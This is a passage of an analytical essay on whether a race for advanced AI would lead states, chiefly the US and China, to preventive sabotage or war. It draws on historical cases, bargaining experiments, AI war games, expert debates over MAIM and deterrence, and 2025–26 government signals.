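In most of these cases, the state that feared the shift wanted to keep an advantage rather than have both sides give up a weapon. The cases are therefore better evidence for Burdette and Demelash's view that states may fight to preserve a monopoly than for the claim that an accommodating rival will attack.

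The Soviet Union after 1945 is the nearest match. In 1946 the American government proposed international control of atomic energy, but it would have kept its bombs until the inspection system was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first. Most historians doubt that Stalin would have given up his own program on any terms, in which case he was not an accommodating rival. But if they are wrong, the Soviet Union is the one historical rival that faced something like an unneeded lead, and it responded by catching up.

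Iran's case comes close to an unneeded lead in a different way. The United States abandoned an agreement whose limits Iran was keeping, Iran then built up its capabilities, and the United States and Israel attacked it. As in Chadefaux's theory, an agreement could have kept the power shift small. But this agreement limited only Iran, and the United States, which left it, was also one of the attackers. In an exact match, Iran would have abandoned limits that Israel and the United States were willing to share.

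## Laboratory experiments and war games

History shows what governments did while a rival was growing stronger, but not what they would have done if it had not been. Researchers can make that kind of comparison in laboratory experiments by having students play a game on computers, paying them according to how well they do, and changing one rule at a time.

### Bargaining for money while power shifts

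In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. In each pair, one student proposed how to divide a dollar, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. After a rejection, both lost 20 cents and the computer held a lottery for that dollar and for every later dollar in the game. The responder was the declining side, with a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30% from the second round on.

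After each round, the computer decided at random whether the pair would play another. Half the students played a long game, with a 70% chance of another round, and half played a short one, with a 30% chance. In the long game, fighting at once was worth about $2.13 to the responder, and the best peace the proposer could credibly offer was worth about $1.56. In the short game, fighting was worth 80 cents and the best peace about $1.07. In theory, responders should therefore reject every first offer in the long game and accept any offer of at least 73 cents in the short game.

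The students only partly behaved this way. They rejected 58% of first offers in the long game and 53% in the short one, a gap that could easily be chance. With practice, they rejected 63% and 51%. If the length of the game made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise 8% of the time, by a one-sided test. Many rejections in the short game made sense, because even practiced proposers offered only 63 cents on average, which left responders better off fighting. Offers of at least 70 cents are a fairer test of the theory, which predicts that responders will reject all of them in the long game and almost none in the short one. Practiced responders rejected 61% of these offers in the long game and 35% in the short one.

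Power shifted by the same amount in both games, so Tingley did not compare conflict with and without a shift. His result suggests that a given shift is more dangerous when the declining side expects to live with it for longer. A rival that expects an AI lead to last for decades is closer to the long game, and one that expects to catch up within two years is closer to the short game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a longer future made restraint easier, but only through threats of later punishment. A declining side may be too weak to carry out those threats.

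In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang tested the same theory on 470 students in Nanjing. Their game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made the offers. Only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of being attacked first could not be a motive. A fight at either stage was for all 20 tokens and cost each player 5. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

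Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 16 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in that stage and had no reason to offer any in the next, so in theory the declining player always fights. In the experiment, declining players fought in the first stage 56.6% of the time. The other versions each changed one feature of this game.

| Version of the game | Value of fighting in the first stage | Theory predicts a fight | Declining players fought |
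|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 tokens | Always | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift | 9 | Never | 41.0% |
| Rising player's offers are binding | 11 | Never | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | Always | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 11 | Always | 37.4% |
| Fight costs 9 tokens | 7 | Never | 26.8% |
| Fight costs 1 token | 15 | Always | 71.8% |

The size of the shift, the ability to bind oneself and the cost of fighting all affected how often players fought in the direction the theory predicts, but much less strongly. Caution probably explains part of the shortfall. A baseline player who refused a full 10-token offer gave up a certain 10 tokens for an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. Even so, 46.8% of players who got the full offer fought, compared with 25.1% when the shift was smaller.

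Abbink and colleagues made the shift smaller by cutting the declining player's odds in the first stage from 80% to 70%. This makes fighting less attractive even to a player who ignores the second stage, so the drop from 57% to 41% may overstate how much fear of decline mattered.

Binding offers provide a cleaner test, because the odds and costs of fighting stayed the same. Conflict fell by 12 points, and it might have fallen further if rising players had made better use of their power to bind themselves. In 42% of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens the other player could expect from fighting, and 60% of those offers led to a fight, compared with 32% of offers of 11 or more.

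Rising players averaged about the same when they could make binding offers (3.6 tokens a round) as when they could not (3.7), while the declining players' average rose from 10.2 to 11.8 with binding offers. If states behave like these students, a leader that makes a binding commitment may prevent an attack, but most of the benefit may go to its rival.

Two minutes of chat reduced conflict more than binding offers did, although in theory talk should change nothing. Many pairs settled on an equal split. Declining players who received 5 tokens in the first stage fought 31% of the time after chatting, compared with 66% in the baseline. Those who accepted the 5 tokens were relying on the rising player for the rest of their share. In every version without binding offers, the rising player also announced its next planned offer, but this made no measurable difference. Conversation seems to reassure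 people more than an announcement alone does. This gives some support to Patell and Guest's emphasis on regular talks, although the students had no history of deceiving each other, as rivals might.

Other experiments support this. When researchers tested both of Fearon's explanations for war, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference once power was shifting. In a game of rivalry designed by Villeval and her co-authors, players fought most when economic prospects were declining and least when they were improving. A model with psychological costs and reciprocity can explain that pattern, so people may be reacting to more than the expected payoffs.

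### What the laboratory leaves out

A fight in the baseline game cost each student one yuan, or about 15 US cents. The experiments show that the mechanism can work on people who have small stakes and know the rules, but cannot show how a government weighs nuclear retaliation. Encouragingly, raising the cost of a fight from 5 tokens to 9 nearly ended fighting in the later rounds. But players cannot be destroyed, so the games leave out the fear for survival that could revive the motive for a costly war.

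An attack in these games also settles the dispute for good, whereas a strike on a data center might only delay the leader. The students knew the exact odds before and after the shift, but a government has to guess whether a shift is coming at all.

Tingley argues that there is no clear reason why political leaders would respond in the opposite direction from students, and he suspects that experienced people would follow the theory more closely. He had a little evidence for this. Students who played just after a lecture on repeated games were an estimated 9% more likely to reject the first offer, with a margin of error from 5% less likely to 25% more. His subjects played against anonymous opponents, however, whereas leaders know whom they are facing. In a game about striking first, Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their own compatriots.

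The main limitation of these games for studying an unneeded lead is that power shifts whether or not the rising player wants it to. That player can share the money but can't offer to stay weak. In a direct test, the two sides could agree to limit their power, and the declining side would earn the most under those limits. Experimenters would then observe what the declining side did when the other side grew stronger anyway.

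Dong and Huang (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a design that is closer to an AI rivalry. Economic integration gives the players more to divide but speeds up the power shift, and in some versions the level of integration is a choice rather than fixed. The declining side can also use sanctions to reduce the shift, an option short of war. Sabotaging an AI project would be a similar option.

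### War games about AI

Players in a war game can try actions that no experimenter listed for them. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". AI progress in the game continues at about its recent real-world pace or faster. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in all.

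In reported war games, AI races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This preventive action came very late, when the losing bloc had little time left to act. Teams sometimes used force earlier, but mostly over Taiwan. The resulting disruption to chip supplies slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

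Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was more frequent than the use of force and among the most common events in all the games. A state that steals is trying to catch up rather than hold the leader back, which fits Mueller's suggestion that a trailing state may prefer spying on a leader to attacking it.

Agreements were harder to reach. Cooperation usually required a government to nationalize companies or form partnerships with them. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust one another and often resorted to deception. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination.

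Running the games also convinced the facilitators that it is critical for an agreement to protect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They became more willing to accept China "winning", especially if such an agreement protects Western states. The agreement would limit how the winner uses its lead, so other states would face the problem of whether they could trust the winner to keep to it.

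In the war games, teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which left several powerful actors instead of one. Some of the attacks may therefore have been moves in a close contest rather than a last attempt to stop one state from gaining a permanent advantage.

The lessons come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. When they say that something happened "often", they are giving their judgment as experienced observers, so the word can't be compared directly with the 57% rate from Nanjing. People who have run dozens of games may also remember a missile strike better than a dull agreement that held.

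### How the rules can produce the result

*Intelligence Rising* deals with conditions that resemble a race, and every team wants the technology from the start. Players can agree to slow down, but no team starts as a rival that would have been content if nobody had built the technology. The game is therefore better suited to studying what happens once a race is under way than whether the race was necessary.

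A game's ending can also make players more willing to attack than a government would be. The sessions averaged about four and a half hours, and players in any such exercise know that it will end. If nothing is played out after the last turn, they never face retaliation that would have come later. Suppose the losing team would gain 25 from an attack and lose 30, with 20 of that loss coming from retaliation after the final turn. Within the game the team loses only 10, so it attacks, but a government would hold back because it would suffer the full loss.

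The prize can have a similar effect. A rule that the first team to finish takes everything sets the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage at 100%. An attack worth 25 on that assumption would be worth only 2.5 to a government that put the chance at 10%, so it would not be worthwhile if it meant losing 10.

Players bring their own assumptions to the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that participants knew more about AI risk and safety over the years. People from AI policy circles have often read that the loser of an AI race might attack, and they may act this out in the game. One purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and the facilitators say that running it has greatly increased their own concern about a war over AI. Their concern may be justified, but players are likely to encounter the dangers of a race in a game built to illustrate them.

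A better test would have different groups play the same game but vary one thing they are told, such as whether a lead lasts forever or the other side catches up in two years. Even 43 games would allow only a rough comparison. If the losing side attacked in 60% of the games in one half and 30% in the other, the difference would be about twice its standard error.

### Beliefs about the shift

The experiments provide some evidence that the size of a shift in power affects how often people fight, and better evidence that the ability to make binding promises does. They provide less evidence about beliefs, because the experimenter announces the odds and the players have no reason to doubt them.

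War games reintroduce beliefs, but players usually bring their own instead of being assigned them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players' beliefs about the first-mover advantage were linked to their choices. Because those beliefs weren't assigned, the link may reflect something else, such as how much the players already distrusted China.

Neither the experiments nor the war games show whether gradual shifts in power cause less conflict than sudden ones, as the theory predicts. In both Tingley's experiment and the Nanjing one, the whole shift happened in a single step. In *Intelligence Rising*, the losing bloc attacked near the end of the game. That fits the theory if players saw deployment as a sudden jump in power, but they may instead have been saving their most drastic moves for the last turn.

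## Expert assessments of attacks on AI projects

Analysts disagree widely about whether a government would attack a foreign AI project to stop it. Unlike students in an experiment, who know what they can win by fighting, or war-game players, who learn from a facilitator whether an attack has worked, a government would have to judge its own chances. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash think a war over AGI is improbable. Most of these writers treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but the reasoning also applies with the roles reversed. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia cannot hope to compete in AI.

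### Why a race might lead to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. So a state that wants to survive has a motive to stop the project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control.

This makes the leader's task harder than it was in the earlier decision rule. There, the rival gained 4 by acting when the leader had a 40% chance of a decisive advantage and a 20% chance of exploiting it. If there is also a 10% chance that the leader loses control of the finished system, and this would be just as bad for the rival, the gain from acting rises to 5.6. Even if the rival were certain that the leader meant no harm, it would still gain 2 by acting. Promises of good conduct can't fully remove the rival's motive,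 because a well-meaning leader may still be careless.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think a destabilizing AI project is fairly easy to sabotage. A rival can start with the less severe attacks and escalate only if these fail. They conclude that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position, even without a treaty. Delaney points out that they make two separate claims: that this kind of deterrence is the default, and that governments should try to make it more stable. A person could accept the first and still think the situation is terrible.

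The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state retaliates after its enemy has launched a nuclear attack. But under MAIM, a state has to attack a country that has so far only developed AI. Leaders may find this much harder to do, and other governments may find it much harder to excuse.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the speed of AI progress makes attack more likely. Cold War governments had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up talks between their militaries. A government watching a rival's AI project might believe it had only weeks or months before it was too late to act. If it thought that the rival would soon be able to disable its nuclear weapons, it might attack on incomplete information. (Brundage calls this preemptive war, but it is preventive in the terms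 used here.)

### If the leader does not stop

A threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if the leader backs down. If the leader carries on, the rival must either attack or accept an outcome it has called intolerable.

A threat can therefore make races less common but attacks more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a threat the leader has an 80% chance of racing and the rival attacks in one race out of ten. The chance of an attack is 8%. Now suppose the rival publicly commits itself to attacking. The leader half believes this, so its chance of racing falls to 40%, but the rival now attacks in six races out of ten because it does not want to look weak. The chance of an attack rises to 24%. Evidence that a threat discourages racing would thus not be enough to show that it makes war less likely.

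Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might not stop. It might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. American officials might regard backing down as weakness, or expect to carry on in better protected or more dispersed facilities. As Rendall and colleagues note, Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Officials who would accept that risk might well accept a risk of sabotage too.

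Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and he puts the probability of this at about 70%. The second is that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months, which he gives about 60% if the first claim is true. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war, which he gives about 60% if the first two are true.

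| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose almost all its power | 30% |
| China expects this but does not delay American development by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

Delaney reports only the 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his definition of the second claim, that chance should be 42%, because the delay occurs in both of the last two rows. The last row is the dangerous one because one nuclear power has damaged a project that another values very highly, and the second power has refused to stop.

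These figures are one analyst's guesses. The attack might be a cyberattack that leads only to cyberattacks in return, so 17% is not the probability of war. Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the second estimate depends on the third. A threat so effective that China never had to carry it out would fall in the second row, even though deterrence aims for this result.

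He thinks the United States would be more likely to back down if China offered to limit its own development in return. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, it would probably provoke escalation. He also thinks that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably be willing to make the offer. So MAIM is most likely to end in an agreement when the rival is willing to limit its own development. But in that case the leader could have had the agreement without being attacked first.

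### Why a rival might hold back

Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. Their paper, which also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines several variables that pressure governments to take preventive military action, and beliefs are among the most important. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes the paper's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

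Their RAND colleague Karl Mueller argues that the race would lead to an attack only if it made leaders more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. He sees no obvious reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI than in others, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. States have always had plenty of enemies, yet wars between them are rare, and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks when they go to war.

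These writers and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different kinds of attack. Burdette and Demelash consider military action, while the lower steps of the MAIM ladder are espionage and covert sabotage, which states already use against each other. Delaney expects attacks to become much less likely as they become more severe. Mueller thinks that wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter because everyone can see how damaging they would be. Both sides could be mostly right if sabotage is quite likely and war very unlikely. They would still disagree about whether sabotage would lead to war.

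Rendall and colleagues believe that an AI race would make war more likely, but they take seriously several reasons why a preventive war might not happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has dealt with one. An attack might not eliminate a rival's program. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

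Their main reply is that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that either country might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The Cuban case only partly supports them, because everyone recognized the missiles as weapons, and President Kennedy chose a blockade and a negotiated deal instead of an air strike.

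Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions over Taiwan. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. A race could therefore contribute indirectly to such attacks, even if neither government would start a war over AI alone.

### Whether leaders will believe in a decisive advantage

Delaney expects China's government to become much more aware of what AI can do over the next few years. But he notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's approach of training ever larger language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough might surprise China and leave it no time to attack. He also thinks it is easier to spy on a foreign AI project than to predict its effects, so China could know exactly what American companies had built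 and still misjudge what it meant.

Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time. They think a state that was temporarily ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less reason to try anything drastic.

A rival government's disbelief in superintelligence could protect the leader for a while, but a government can change its mind quickly when it sees new evidence. If it is convinced only near the end of a race, it will have little time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a government that dismisses superintelligence is likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

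Disbelief in superintelligence is an especially weak safeguard against attack by a rival that is willing to accept limits on AI. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to attack anyone over it, but it also has little reason to make concessions to prevent it. It might accept limits for other reasons, such as fear of unemployment or of losing control over information. But a rival that wants limits because it fears superintelligence already has the belief that makes an attack attractive.

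Import AI infers from the RAND paper that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but could also make them consider attacking. Mueller advises a leading state with a nervous rival not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. He admits that the American government has little influence over what is said about AGI, because companies make bold claims about it to attract investment. Delaney observes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race would want China to worry more. People who want mutual limits have a similar problem, because the arguments for limits also make a rival's lead seem intolerable.

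### How much a rival can see

A rival that believes AI could give a decisive advantage must still estimate how close the leader is to one. Brundage thinks governments will have a moderately good idea of this by default. A few firms in a few countries produce the most advanced chips, and large data centers need a lot of money and electricity, so outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a country has.

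Brundage admits that such estimates can mislead, because a country may use computers located in another, and a better algorithm gets better results from the same chips. A rival could count every chip correctly and still misjudge how capable the leader's systems are.

Delaney expects spies to fill some of these gaps, because American companies probably won't be secure enough to keep China from following their technical progress. He also thinks the risk of attack depends on how quickly AI improves. China will not notice very fast progress in time to act, and very slow progress may never give the United States a decisive advantage, so the risk is greatest when the process takes from several months to a few years.

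Mazarr objects that MAIM relies on unreliable intelligence and lacks a clear threshold for attack. Delaney describes how a leader might exploit the unclear threshold by enlarging its projects gradually, so that no single step seems worth a war. He replies that a vague threat can still deter, as when Russian pilots avoid NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get them shot down. He adds that a rival can reveal its limits by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to talk before it does anything worse.

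These replies work best if the leader can tell what is happening to it. A pilot knows when a fighter jet is following him, but a company whose training run fails may not know whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake, and it may not tell its government. If the rival keeps its sabotage secret to avoid retaliation, the sabotage cannot also serve as a warning, and a leader that receives no warning may go further than it otherwise would.

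### How long an attack would delay a project

Analysts disagree about whether an attack could delay an AI project long enough to matter. Delaney thinks it probably could, because developers concentrate their computing power in a few places. Dispersing or protecting it would take time and money, which would itself slow the leader and help the rival catch up. But a leader that had already taken these precautions might carry on despite repeated attacks.

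The value of a delay depends on how the rival uses it. If the leader is twelve months ahead and an attack delays it by six, a rival that keeps developing AI at its old pace halves the gap. A rival that has stopped developing AI in the hope of mutual limits gets six months to negotiate, but does not catch up. It therefore gains little from a single act of sabotage unless the leader then agrees to limits. If the leader refuses, the rival has a reason to start racing.

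A state may attack even when it is unlikely to succeed. Mueller notes that defenses deter a state only if it has much to lose by trying. He also doubts that a threat to respond in kind would deter a state that was losing the race, because it would have less to lose in AI and might gladly accept damage to its own projects in exchange for damage to the leader's. He attributes this point to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on MAIM that he co-wrote.

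The leader would therefore have to credibly threaten something worse than retaliation in kind. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably help to deter large attacks on AI infrastructure. But nuclear retaliation would not be credible below some level of damage, and neither side can be sure where that level is. Attacks small enough for a state to deny are also likely to achieve less, which limits the danger from each one but may tempt a rival to try several.

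### What nuclear weapons change

The leader's nuclear weapons make it dangerous for the rival to attack the leader's data centers. The rival also has less reason to attack if it expects its own nuclear weapons to keep protecting it from conquest.

Fearon's essay on AGI is mainly about how a state's own weapons protect it. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but which the United States cannot safely invade. Great wealth and a superior army do not solve this problem, and he sees no reason why wealth from AGI would. To solve it, a state would need either a reliable way to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could be used or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks a technologically capable opponent could find ways around either one, even without AGI of its own.

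Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The stronger side does not necessarily win, because the weaker side may care more about the outcome. A government fighting for its survival would probably outbid one that merely wanted to dominate it. If he is right, a rival that falls behind in AI can expect to lose money, influence and perhaps some disputed territory, but not its independence. Under the bargaining theory described earlier, losses of that size rarely justify a war between nuclear powers.

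Rendall and colleagues reply that Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. This is a fair objection to dismissing superintelligence altogether. It weakens Fearon's military argument less, because much of that argument rests on specific obstacles, such as the impossibility of rehearsing a first strike.

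Fearon also responds to people who think superintelligence could overcome any obstacle short of the laws of physics. He argues that if they are right, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. The rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. On this view, a leader that justifies racing by claiming such extreme powers for superintelligence also strengthens its rival's reasons for attacking.

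A rival may act on a mistaken fear. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike would be unlikely even if AI improved its chances of success, because few leaders would find the political gains worth the danger. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. States would also respond to better first-strike capabilities by changing how they protect and control their own weapons, and some of these changes could themselves be dangerous.

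Even a dominant state may prefer to leave its rival alone. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state is almost certain to win, from an overwhelming one, with which it can win while losing or risking almost nothing. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, trying to subdue China might still mean losing trade, diverting resources from very rapid growth at home, or risking retaliation with a few surviving warheads. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to hold back for these reasons, they would have less to fear from falling behind.

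### Whether a large lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should race in order to make AI safe. If it were a year ahead of China, it could stop for six months to fix a dangerous flaw and still finish first. If it were only a few weeks ahead, it might feel that it had to continue. Aschenbrenner also expected that a large lead would let the United States negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

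The argument for a lead is serious when the rival would race anyway. Two states that are level may both cut corners, but a lead gives one of them the chance to avoid this. A lead also gives some protection if the rival agrees to limits and then cheats. Advocates of restraint need an answer for this case, and verification is only a partial answer because it doesn't yet exist.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow China's government, with bearable losses. They also doubt that an American government would use its lead for safety, and think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. An American monopoly might even help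 somebody establish a dictatorship in the United States.

While the leader pauses to make its system safe, the rival can see that the leader is nearly finished and may still be able to stop it. If the risk of an attack during the pause were, for illustration, 2% a month, a six-month pause would carry a total risk of about 11%. The leader could lower this risk by letting the rival verify the pause, but that would require much the same inspections as an agreement on mutual limits.

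The argument for a large lead mostly fails if both sides are willing to stop, because they can then take as long as the safety work requires, instead of the few months that one side's lead allows. The leader may still want a small lead in case the rival cheats. This could be compatible with peace if the lead is too small to make the rival expect permanent subjection.

Kreps favors speed for a different reason. She wants to shorten the murky period before AGI, which she compares to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she expects it to help governments predict how an opponent will interpret their actions. States and companies could build their own systems for simulating crises and agree on common formats for comparing results.

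She assumes that governments can observe each other's test results and computing power. But she recognizes that a state that reveals its progress may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival does not, so she suggests that states open up in small steps that others can check. She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which makes the uncertain period long enough to be worth shortening. Brundage, however, predicts that AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, going faster would shorten the uncertain period by much less.

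Kreps's argument is about misunderstanding, but better information does not solve a commitment problem. Speed can worsen that problem, because a fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one. If the rival is accommodating, the two states could have the transparency she wants without the speed, because inspectors checking that both sides kept to their limits would also tell each side what the other was doing.

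### Alternatives to threats

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups. A state can protect its AI projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or make peace more attractive through reassurance and rewards. These approaches often conflict. Leaving projects open to attack may reassure a rival but also makes an attack easier. Sharing information can reduce suspicion but also help an attacker. The forces needed for retaliation may look like preparations for war. Mueller favors measures that avoid these conflicts, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace attacks, because they make an attack less attractive without threatening anyone.

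Mazarr doubts that a threat to attack a nuclear power over its AI program would be credible, which is one reason he prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also calls for resilience, but not for mutual restraint. They drew inspiration from measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible.

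The two proposals lower different terms in the decision rule. Resilience lowers *s*, the chance that an attack works, while assurance lowers *p*, the chance that the leader exploits its advantage, and mutual restraint lowers *q*, the chance that it gains such an advantage. If resilience alone reduced *s* from 0.5 to 0.4, the rival's gain from acting would fall from 4 to 3.2, so a rival that would lose 2 by carrying out sabotage would still benefit overall. If mutual restraint also halved *q* to 0.2, the gain would fall to 1.6, which is less than that loss.

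A state can begin rideout alone, without knowing what kind of rival it has, whereas restraint needs a willing partner and some way to check compliance. Rideout is therefore a reasonable precaution against a rival that would race anyway. If the rival is accommodating, however, a state that relies only on rideout gives up restraint, the measure that would most reduce the rival's fear.

The state that is behind may have the most to gain from a rideout strategy. If China were confident that its government and nuclear forces could survive American AGI, it would have much less reason to try to stop the United States from building it. The United States would therefore benefit from some of China's defenses, and would have a reason not to use AI to undermine China's nuclear deterrent. The same would be true for China if it were ahead.

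Brundage would threaten force only in extreme cases, and only to enforce safety and security standards that states had already agreed on. He thinks this differs from a preventive attack because everyone would know in advance what counted as a violation. The difference is real, but it matters less if the violator has nuclear weapons and disputes the evidence. He would also reward compliance, for example with early access to the commercial benefits of AI.

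A government's best choice among these measures depends partly on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Delaney shows that different preferences about MAIM can lead to opposite policies. Someone who thinks that only a long pause can make AI safe might want American projects to remain somewhat open to foreign spies and sabotage, so that China could slow them without using missiles. Someone who wants the United States to win would protect the projects as well as possible and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research on verification. Verification is particularly useful to an accommodating rival, which otherwise has no good way to prove that it is keeping to the limits it asks for.

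## What governments and their advisers said and did in 2025 and 2026

An American president deciding whether to hold back would want to know whether China would do the same. As far as is publicly known, neither government has proposed a mutual limit on building powerful AI to the other, so nobody has seen how either would respond. The available evidence is about whether China is racing to superintelligence now, and experts disagree about that.

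### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story of two countries racing to superintelligence is mainly an American one. He calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a book chapter. Rendall and colleagues cite him and give examples. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

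Some Chinese policy fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. In August 2025 the State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Judging by these targets, the government seems more interested in spreading useful AI through its economy than in being first to build a superintelligent system. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI.

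Other evidence points towards a race. The Chinese government has planned since 2017 to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. A month later the technology company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, and its chief executive named AGI as the company's main goal. DeepSeek, which makes some of China's best-known models, also says it is trying to build AGI. American technology companies spend far more, but China could still be racing.

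*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), falls between these two views. It finds that China's motives are mixed and changing. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. This seems the most plausible reading, because it explains why Chinese companies talk about AGI while government targets are mostly about adoption. It also means that a judgment about China made in 2025 could be out of date by 2027.

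None of this settles whether China would have accepted limits, which is the second step of the claim. A government may refuse limits even if it isn't racing, because it doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centers or because a freeze would leave it permanently in second place. It may also be racing but willing to stop as soon as its rival does.

Public statements can't settle whether a government wants limits or time to catch up either, because it might call for cooperation in both cases. If a government that wants limits would do so 90% of the time and one that wants time to catch up would do so 70% of the time, an observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be only 56% confident, after hearing the call, that the government wants limits. An observer would learn more from China's response to a specific American offer, such as a cap on the size of training runs with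 inspections on both sides. Even then, China might reject the terms of inspection rather than the cap, much as the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for atomic energy in 1946.

### What the American government has signaled

There is much better evidence that the United States is racing, at least in the sense of trying to stay ahead. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. His government's action plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues also quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

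"Dominance" can mean several things, and a country can dominate the AI market without being able to disarm anyone. Much of the action plan is about deregulation, power plants and selling American technology abroad, so the language supports the first step of the claim only if winning includes building the most powerful systems well before anyone else. American companies are trying to do that, and their government has mostly encouraged them.

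Trump's vocabulary makes his intentions harder to read. He dislikes the term "AI" and calls the technology "super intelligence" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their new talks, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "AI Dialogue". So when Trump says the United States is proud to lead the world in superintelligence, he probably means AI in general. Chinese officials presumably know this. But if Washington wanted to assure Beijing that it was not building superintelligence in the strict sense, it would first need a separate term for that kind of system.

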